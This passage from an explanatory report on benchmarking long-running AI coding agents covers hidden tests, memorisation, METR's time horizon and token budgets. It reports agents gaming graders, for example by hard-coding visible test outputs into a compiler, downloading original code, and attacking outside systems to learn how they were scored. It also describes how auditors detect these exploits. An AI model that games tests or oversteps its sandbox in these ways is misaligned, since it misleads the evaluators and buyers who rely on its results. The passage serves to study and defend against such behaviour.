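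Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from programs that were incomplete or badly integrated. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written the features as separate pieces that couldn't exchange information. Because agents pass nearly all the visible tests on every task, the gap is close to the share of hidden tests they fail. If larger programs are harder to get right, the gap would grow with code size even if no agent cheated. The result is therefore better evidence that visible tests become less reliable as programs grow than that agents cheat more on larger programs.

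One of the rare exploits shows how a harness can encourage cheating. An agent that had to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the harness kept whichever version passed the most visible tests.

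Adding visible tests didn't reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it rose by 25 points.

### What a model may remember

When a benchmark asks an agent to rebuild public software, the original source code is already online, often with copies, tests, manuals and years of discussion, and developers train models on much of this material. A model is less likely to reproduce the 16,000 lines of gotree from memory than a 17-line bug fix. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found, in experiments with small models and mathematics problems, that recall depends on the length of the solution. But a long task contains hundreds of smaller decisions, such as how to divide the program or handle an unusual input, and remembering some of them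 can save an agent hours of work.

Remembered code can also look different from the original. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model's version of a function from its training data scored only 0.23 out of 1 against the original on a standard measure of text overlap, but produced the same output for every input tested. A search for copied text could easily miss this. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) notes that developers try to remove exact copies of benchmark questions from training data, but close variants are extremely hard to detect, and some may have arisen independently.

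MirrorCode's agents can't look up the original source, but they may still remember it. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild programs that showed signs of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memory may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them, and expects agents to do similarly well on unfamiliar code.

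The comparison is weaker if the memorised programs were also the harder ones, because memory could have helped on every program and still not have been enough on those. The leaderboard's use of Ada makes it harder to paste in remembered code, but the agent can still remember the design. A stronger test would give the same agent a public program and an unpublished one of similar size and difficulty.

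Rules can't stop agents from using remembered solutions either. *ProgramBench* (2026), another benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, requires an agent that recognises the program to work only from the program's behaviour and manual. A grader can check whether the agent downloaded the source, but a model has no way to set aside what it learned in training.

How much this matters depends on the buyer. A company porting a popular open-source library will benefit from whatever the model has memorized about it, but a company with a private billing system won't, and may expect too much if it relies on a score from public software.

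### Private code and fresh tasks

Using private code, as Specific Labs does in its Real-SWE tasks, is the most direct remedy, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test or looking for faults like those OpenAI's engineers found in SWE-bench Verified.

Private code may not stay private either. When a tester runs a commercial model, the harness sends the files that the agent reads to the model's developer. A bug fix may reveal a few files, but an agent that works for hours can read most of a project. The tester then has to trust every developer whose model it tests not to train on the code.

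The alternative is to keep writing new tasks. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, who did most of MirrorCode's engineering, said that benchmarks cost more to build as the tasks AI can do become more impressive. He thought that three engineers would have made the work much faster, and guessed that AI tools had roughly doubled his own speed. He also said that by the time of the interview, models could already solve many tasks he had created early in the project. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggested releasing a few hard tasks first to find out whether models can already do them before building the rest.

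Results on fresh tasks also can't be compared directly with older results. If one model scores 30% on the spring tasks and another scores 40% on the autumn tasks, the second model may be better or its tasks may be easier. The tester can find out by running the first model on the autumn tasks, but that means paying for many more long runs, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

MirrorCode compromises by publishing 22 of its 25 programs and keeping three private. Outsiders can inspect most of the benchmark, and a large difference between the public and private scores would be a warning. But each private program accounts for a third of the private score, so a small difference would mean little.

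### Defences and what they cost

Hidden tests stop an agent from passing by memorising the visible answers, but they don't protect a grader that the agent can reach. MirrorCode therefore copies the finished code to a separate container for scoring, so the agent can't tamper with the grader. That container doesn't include the original program, so the agent's version can't secretly call it. Hiding every test would make the specification dilemma worse, so most SWE-Marathon tasks keep some tests visible, although agents can overfit to them.

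Network limits stop an agent from downloading the original program, as Desai and colleagues say agents have done on FrontierSWE. They also protect other people's systems. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a July evaluation had attacked outside systems, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. But every exploit in the SWE-Marathon audit took place on the agent's own machine, where network limits make no difference. The limits also make the work less realistic, since programmers routinely look up documentation and install other people's packages. Only six of SWE-Marathon's 20 tasks run offline.

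Designers can also look for exploits in their own tasks before release. Desai and colleagues had agents search the graders for blind spots, fixed those they found, and retested the tasks. The project's records list 12 exploits removed this way. Epoch AI ran a similar exercise on MirrorCode, and no agent managed to cheat on the current version.

Repairing graders against exploits seems to work better when the tasks are similar. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) repeatedly had one agent attack graders and another repair them. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, the success rate of previously reported exploits fell from 62% to 0%, and honest solutions still passed as often as before. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the exploit success rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The KernelBench tasks resemble each other, so one repair can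 protect many of them. Bercovich and colleagues found that exploits on command-line benchmarks were specific to each task. Long benchmarks look more like Terminal-Bench, because a Kubernetes port and a copy of Slack need different graders, and somebody has to attack each one separately.

Transcript audits look for anything that earlier checks missed. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how the center uses AI tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations. Long runs are harder to audit because they produce so much text. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that places everything in a run on one timeline. Some entries are plain records, such as how many tokens the agent used or when the harness compacted the history.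 Others are labels that a model assigns, such as "testing" or "writing", from categories the evaluators define beforehand. A reviewer can click on any entry to read the original text.

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate Transect on a research project of almost 13 million tokens, carried out by an agent running Claude Opus 4.7. The main agent delegated work to other agents 79 times, and they produced 89% of the tokens, so a reviewer who read only the main agent's log would have missed most of what happened. The timeline showed much routine work and paper-writing but little sustained effort to generate hypotheses, which might not have been clear from the finished paper. The demonstration covered a single run and wasn't a search for cheating, so it doesn't show how many exploits the tool would find.

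The labels can also be wrong. Transect can collect labels from several models and report how much they agree, but Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement doesn't make a label correct, and that only a comparison with expert judgement could establish whether it is. The evaluator chooses the judge, the categories and how finely to divide the log, and different reasonable choices may lead to different findings. Transect saves these choices so that others can check them.

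Judges do worse still without the agent's reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for exploits at a setting where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of the exploits when given the agent's reasoning and 44% when given only the actions and their results.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) detects exploits without using judges. It plants shortcuts, such as a hidden solution, in the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and records whether the agent uses them. Every recorded case is genuine, but the method misses any exploit that its designers did not plant. The planted shortcuts also change the tasks, so the rate of exploitation may differ from that on the original benchmark.

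### How to score a caught exploit

SWE-Marathon scores a caught exploit as zero. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 20 pass honestly, 54 fail honestly and 26 end in a caught exploit, matching GPT-5.5's 26% exploit rate. Its score is 20%. If the tester leaves out the exploits, the score rises to 20 out of 74, or 27%. That would be fair only if the agent cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats after deciding that a job is infeasible, as in the Kubernetes run, leaving out the exploits would remove likely failures from the score.

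Rerunning the 26 with the loophole closed would probably give a score between 20% and 27%. This is the best way to measure what the agent can do without cheating, so it suits a diagnostic benchmark. A deployment benchmark should score the 26 as zero, because the buyer asked for a program and didn't get one. Reruns would also reward cheating with a second attempt, and each can cost hundreds of dollars.

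A run caught exploiting the grader has to score zero on the whole task. Desai and colleagues note that runs caught by their checks could still earn high partial scores on the remaining tests, so a benchmark with partial credit could still reward most of the exploit.

A model's flag alone isn't enough to justify a zero. If 10% of 1,000 runs contain exploits, GPT-5.4 at the setting above would flag 82 of the 100 exploited runs and 45 honest ones, so about a third of its flags would be false. Without access to the agent's reasoning, about half would be false. SWE-Marathon's graders mainly rely on mechanical checks, such as whether a protected file has changed, so most of its zeros don't depend on a judge. Where no such check exists, a person should read the flagged run before anyone changes its score.

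Sometimes the task is flawed. If a designer leaves the answers in the working folder, an agent may open them while listing the files, without intending to cheat. The designer should then fix the task and rerun every agent on it, including those that passed, because some of them may have used the answers without anyone noticing.

In another 47 SWE-Marathon runs, the agent attempted a bypass but didn't ship one. An agent that probes the grader and then returns to honest work should keep the score its program earns, unless it has already read the answers. Testers should still report attempts and caught exploits next to the pass rate, because a buyer can't tell from the pass rate alone whether an agent fails honestly or tampers with the tests, and an agent that tampers is much more dangerous to leave alone with a company's code.

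## Human baselines and the time horizon

A pass rate of 30% means little to a buyer who doesn't know how much work the tasks involve. Testers can express that work as a human baseline, the time skilled people need for the same tasks. METR combines these times with an agent's results to get its time horizon, the length of task at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The time horizon is the nearest thing to a common unit for long coding sessions, but it depends on human baselines, and METR has measured very few of them for tasks that take a working day or more.

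### How METR times people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. A task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. The longest take up to 30 hours.

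METR hires contractors to attempt the tasks and times their work. The contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

The contractors have little or no prior knowledge of the code, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. On a small set of issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents performed as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If these ratios held elsewhere, a task that METR rates at five hours would take an engineer who knows the code between 17 minutes and an hour.

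The contractors may also have worked more slowly than they could have. METR has acknowledged that they were not very well incentivised, according to the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. The post defines the horizon differently, based on where the model's success curve meets the human one. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had basically caught up with METR's contractors, but its horizon would be only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks.

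Pay can affect who takes part as well as how hard they try. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe a separate METR study in which pay was cut from $150 to $50 an hour. They believe the lower rate changed which developers joined.

Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the tasks that take a minute or more succeeded. Suppose four contractors try to add credit notes to the invoicing program from the earlier example. Three succeed, in 3, 4 and 8 hours, and one gives up after 10. METR would use the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the cube root of 3 × 4 × 8, or about 4.6 hours. The ordinary average would be 5 hours. METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary averages would make its human times about 25% longer.

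METR leaves out the fourth contractor's ten hours, as it does other failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Still, ten hours without success is some evidence that the task takes longer than 4.6 hours, and METR concedes that counting failures this way would raise its times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for failed attempts would raise the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

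### From human times to a horizon

Each agent attempts every task several times, and software marks each run as a pass or a failure. METR then assumes that the agent's chance of success falls smoothly as the human time grows:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and b that best fit each model's passes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and p is 1/2.

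The slope is easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The formula can be rewritten as:

p / (1 − p) = exp(b × log₂(h/t))

Each doubling of the task's length therefore multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b), which roughly halves them when b = 0.7. An agent with a 5-hour horizon would have even odds on a 5-hour task and odds of 1 to 2 on a 10-hour task, a success rate of 33%. The constant failure rate that Ord originally proposed would give 25%.

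To find the same agent's 80% horizon, set the odds to 0.8/0.2 = 4:

0.7 × log₂(5/t) = ln 4 = 1.386

log₂(5/t) = 1.98

t = 5 / 2^1.98 = 1.27 hours

An agent with a 5-hour horizon would thus be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to an hour and a quarter. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of about three minutes, but that figure is unreliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. The 80% horizon comes from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent measurement either. An agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon.

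The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 5-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 5 hours in an hour or two. The 19-day MirrorCode run therefore doesn't show that the agent had a 19-day horizon.

A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR found that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer whose work resembles one of the first two groups would find the agent much more or much less reliable than the horizon suggests.

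### Few measured times for long tasks

In January 2026 METR released a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). Of its 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the 14 before. The other 26 times are estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks across the whole set rely on an expert's estimate.

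When METR changed its tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also changed its evaluation software, but attributes only a small share of the differences to this. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose, growth since 2023 looked faster, with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165. The two task sets share 155 tasks, as Zhao points out, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

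A month later the new set was almost too easy. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and reports that the model at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length, but TH1.1 has none longer than 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated.

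With so few long tasks, the result also depends on details that should hardly matter. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways:

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct roughly for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7.2 hours |
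| Use only private tasks and correct for errors | 5.3 hours |

The 9-hour figure is the strangest, because it would give a better agent a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the curve, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter one.

The human times contain large errors, so the correction for them is also large. METR estimates that 80% of individual contractors' times are within a factor of three of the true time, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task is more likely to rank among the longest if somebody overestimated its length, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it can't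 rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

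The human times behind the update seem to be a mixture of measurements and estimates, as in TH1.1. Newsroom America writes that METR rated difficulty by how long human testers took, but also that the added tasks have estimated times. METR's appendix covers both difficulty estimation and baselining. If most of the longest tasks still have only estimated times, measured times remain scarce even though the update has solved the shortage of long tasks.

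The leading models' horizons are now about one working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models that can finish tasks of that length and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper.

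The models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America suggests this is because developers can train a model extensively on coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but this kind of training is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results didn't surprise him.

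Long software projects contain both kinds of work. An agent with a one-week horizon might well port a week's worth of code with a good test suite, but the horizon is weak evidence of whether it would choose a sensible design for a product nobody has built before.

### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

Two outside analyses published in October and November 2026 reached different conclusions about which parts of METR's results hold up. Nguyen and Fithian examined the assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the human time doubles. They fitted a curve that could bend to match the results of 26 models on TH1.1. The curve was nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for the models.

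An improvement from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The adjusted curve also better predicted results on groups of tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had left out of the fit. Most of the improvement in prediction came from now-obsolete models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so this particular flat stretch matters little to a buyer. But the relationship between task length and difficulty may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. If week-long and month-long tasks were about equally hard for agents, going from a week-long to a month-long horizon would look like enormous progress but require little improvement.

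ErnestScribbler tested how errors in the human times affect the horizons. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A systematic error in the human baselines doesn't change the trend, because it affects all models alike. Suppose one model has a horizon of 2 hours and its successor has 4. If METR's contractors were 2.3 times slower than they should have been, the true horizons are 0.87 and 1.74 hours, and the successor's is still twice as long. The trend would change only if the error varied with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suspects that it does, because METR's better contractors may have attempted the harder tasks, but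 couldn't test this without more data from METR. METR raised a similar concern in its January note. Most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

A stable doubling time in the past is also consistent with very different forecasts. The post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth patterns to METR's data and found that all four fit equally well. A steady exponential would reach a 125-year horizon between June 2031 and October 2033, and an accelerating one would reach it between July 2028 and March 2032.

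The same post argues that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold, because its formula ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's own correction goes the other way, suggesting that errors in the human times make the 80% horizons about 20% too short. The two corrections concern different problems, and neither is certain, but the disagreement is serious for a buyer, who is more likely to need an agent that works 80% of the time than one that works half the time. The growth rate is the most reliable part of METR's results and is useful for forecasting, but somebody deciding which jobs to give an agent today needs to know the current horizon.

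### Realism and targeted training

Critics object that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. However, these METR-style horizons are extrapolated from similar models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, not measured by METR. If the companies' figures are based on employees who know the code, their familiarity with it could alone account for a factor of 5 to 18, judging by METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers, but not for the whole gap.

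METR concedes much of this criticism. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and rarely depend on other people, whereas most projects that take months involve collaboration. A horizon of several hours therefore doesn't mean a company can hand all its shorter tasks to an agent. Some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. The horizon also depends on the kind of work, and METR found it 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen.

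METR has some evidence that the trend, unlike the level, carries over to less tidy work. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks of a minute or more on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. Software could score all of these tasks, so the comparison covers only part of the range between a benchmark and a real project.

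Another objection is that developers can raise the horizon without making their models better in general. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) argued that only 14 prompts had shaped the debate about AI in 2025, and that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests. This wouldn't require cheating or access to METR's tasks. If many of the tasks at a critical length are about one subject, training a model on that subject will raise its scores on all of those tasks.

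Most of METR's tasks are private, which makes it harder to train on the tasks themselves. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the time horizon by 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception, at 40%, almost entirely because it did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR considers the results legitimate because the model is good at that type of task in general.

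Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent developers from training models on the same type of work, however, as METR acknowledges in its January note. Developers can train on any type of task that software can grade, so a benchmark that doesn't overstate real performance would need more realistic tasks than the developers' own training material. METR calls this hard. Its choice of tasks may add a further bias, because it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two.

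METR's main defence is that it never meant readers to rely heavily on the exact horizon of any one model. The note describes the growth rate as the most important result, and horizons that range from seconds to hours can establish that rate even if each is off by a factor of two. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that agents are improving quickly, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between agents with horizons of 12 and 16 hours.

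### The cost of timing people on longer work

A benchmark of very long tasks could avoid most of these problems with the human times by measuring them properly, but this is expensive. Suppose a designer has 20 tasks, wants three people to complete each one, and expects an average of 150 hours per attempt. At an assumed $100 an hour, the cost is:

20 tasks × 3 people × 150 hours × $100 = $900,000

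The 9,000 hours are more than three and a half times the 2,529 hours that Kwa and colleagues used for their entire study. The estimate also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only 51% did, as with METR's contractors, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, collecting three successful completion times per task would cost about $1.8 million.

Recruiting developers for these baselines may be harder than paying them. Each 150-hour attempt takes one person nearly four weeks of full-time work, and a human baseline in the usual sense requires working without AI. Becker and colleagues found that more and more developers refused to join their study because they didn't want to work without AI. Developers who would accept four weeks of it may not be typical of the profession, and they may work at a different speed than they do with their usual tools.

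Timing three people would also give only a rough estimate. If individual times varied as much as METR's do, the average would have an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true time. If three people averaged 150 hours on a task, its true time could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 265 hours.

SWE-Marathon relies on its estimates of 40 to 400 hours instead. Three measured attempts at $100 an hour would cost $12,000 for a 40-hour task and $120,000 for a 400-hour one. Estimating costs much less, but if SWE-Marathon's estimates are no better than METR's, a task rated at 150 hours could easily take anywhere from 38 to 600 hours. SWE-Marathon's estimates may well be worse, because METR could check its own only on tasks that people had completed, which tend to be shorter.

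An error of that size would make a horizon nearly meaningless. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7, the formula predicts success on 51% of 38-hour tasks but only 6% of 600-hour tasks. A tester who observed a success rate between those two figures could not tell whether the agent was good or the tasks were shorter than stated.

Timing one person on a task of several weeks has a deeper problem. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that an hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month of work usually splits into parts, and companies would normally assign it to a team. A 400-hour task may therefore be a series of 40-hour tasks rather than a single piece of work ten times as long. An agent that can reliably do the parts, and keep good records between them, might complete projects far beyond its measured horizon. Cotra doubts that this would work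 completely, since dividing up a project well is also a long task. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring how many days a large team would need instead, which would better reflect how much of the work has to happen in sequence. This would be no cheaper, because the designer would have to pay the whole team.

SWE-Marathon can still compare agents with each other whatever the human times are, since the agents all attempt the same tasks. The human times matter when somebody wants to translate a pass rate into weeks of engineering work. Even a partial check of the designers' estimates would help with that. Timing three people on each of five 40-hour tasks would cost about $60,000 if they all succeeded, and would show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low for work of that size. It would not show whether estimates for 400-hour tasks have the same bias.

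## Budgets of tokens, time and money

A time horizon also depends on the agent's budget for each task. An agent stopped at one million tokens may fail a task it would have finished with five million. A single score therefore measures performance at only one budget, and changing the budget can change which agent ranks first.

### Software tasks

To draw the curve, a tester gives the agent a generous limit and records how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. Suppose four out of five runs succeed, after 0.5, 2, 6 and 20 million tokens. The score is then 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 60% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million.

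*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from AISI, plots such curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The software tasks were 86 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run, and 100 from SWE-bench Pro, with a limit of 30 million. The other five benchmarks cover mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and cybersecurity. Six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, attempted each software task ten times in the same harness.

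Larger token budgets improve scores on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, but most of the improvement comes at the lower end of the range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports a gain of about 25% on these two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues start from the most generous budgets that other testers use, about 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 16 million for SWE-bench Pro, and report further gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points. A limit of 1 million tokens would therefore hide much of what these agents can do, but raising the limit beyond 16 million would reveal very little more.

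The curve for SWE-bench Pro may flatten partly because of faults in the benchmark. The six models solved an average of 67% of its tasks at the full budget, and OpenAI has estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Extra tokens don't help when the tests reject a correct fix. The tasks are also small, while an average SWE-Marathon run uses nearly 30 million tokens, so these results don't show where the curve flattens for project-sized work.

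### Cyber tasks

Large budgets made much more difference in AISI's cyber suite, where agents must break into test systems. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks. In July, AISI converted its cyber results into 80% time horizons. For the leading models, the horizon grew from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.

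The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models from the past year, AISI's cyber trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget, which the steeper trend would shorten to 2.9 months. These horizons apply only to cyber tasks, and AISI noted in March that METR's results suggest some software tasks may not benefit from larger budgets in the same way.

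AISI found that across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. The figure for a week may be too high, because on AISI's own fitted curve a 40-hour task needs at most about 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

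### Repeated submissions and shorter runs

McFadyen and colleagues' harness compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. Every run used compaction, so the study can't show how much it contributed. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as solved if any answer was correct.

Letting agents resubmit answers raised their scores on software tasks far more than the largest budgets did. The solve rate rose by 14.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and 10.4 on Terminal-Bench between the first submission and the best result. Telling the agent whether each answer was correct increased the gain on SWE-bench Pro from 12.7 points to 16.0. Two benchmarks with the same token limit can therefore produce quite different scores if only one allows resubmission.

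Scoring an agent by the best of its many answers may also overstate its ability, because a buyer receives only one final version. This hardly matters on SWE-bench Pro, where the models usually kept a correct answer once they had found it, but scoring only the first or last answer lowered the solve rate on most of the other benchmarks.

A tester can also divide the budget among several shorter runs. On Terminal-Bench, ten 1-million-token runs solved 72.0% of tasks at least once, while one 10-million-token run solved 65.7%. But someone then has to pick out the run that worked, and each run needs enough tokens to finish. On SWE-bench Pro, dividing the budget helped only when the total exceeded about 23 million tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems on four benchmarks and also found a point beyond which several shorter sessions do better than one long one.

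Short runs can also give some information about long ones. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026) starts from the observation that average success rises by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubles. On any one task, successful runs need fairly similar numbers of tokens, so the success rate for that task climbs within a narrow range of budgets. Averaging many tasks with different token requirements produces the smooth overall curve.

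With this model, 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens in total, whereas the full evaluation could use 26.75 billion, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. But Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which additional tasks a new model would be able to complete. Short runs may therefore be enough to show that a model has improved, but not that it can now complete a particular week-long project.

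### Choosing a unit

Tokens are the most common unit in these studies, but testers count them differently. In the invoicing session, the history held 150,000 tokens after 50 calls, but the model had taken in 3.8 million, counting the history each time it was resent. A budget of 1 million tokens would never stop the session if it covered only the length of the history, but would end it after about 25 calls if it covered everything the model took in. Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified.

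Wall-clock time matters to a customer who is waiting, but it depends on how fast the provider runs the model that day. If the provider runs the same model twice as fast, the model can do nearly twice as much work within the same time limit.

A limit on steps avoids this problem, but one step may run a single command or a long script. Later steps also consume more tokens because the history is longer. Testers have set limits from 50 to 250 turns on SWE-bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that these two limits correspond to 473,000 and 16 million tokens, or about 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

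Money is the unit most relevant to a buyer, and it accounts for differences in token prices. But low token prices don't guarantee a low cost per success. In the robot-control experiments in *OpenRUA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of the models compared but cost $93.30 per success, while the best result was $11.20.

Money budgets also become outdated quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on mathematics, science and games, so coding sessions may follow a different trend. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. The two results are compatible, since a buyer can get last year's performance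 for much less and still spend as much on this year's model.

An invented pair of agents shows how much the unit matters. Both attempt the same set of tasks:

| Tokens per task | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 2 million | 40% | 25% |
| 4 million | 50% | 40% |
| 8 million | 55% | 55% |
| 16 million | 55% | 65% |

Agent X costs $10 per million tokens, uses 4 million an hour and averages 20,000 per step. Agent Y costs $2.50 per million, uses 8 million an hour and averages 10,000 per step.

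| Limit per task | Agent X | Agent Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | 50% | 40% | X |
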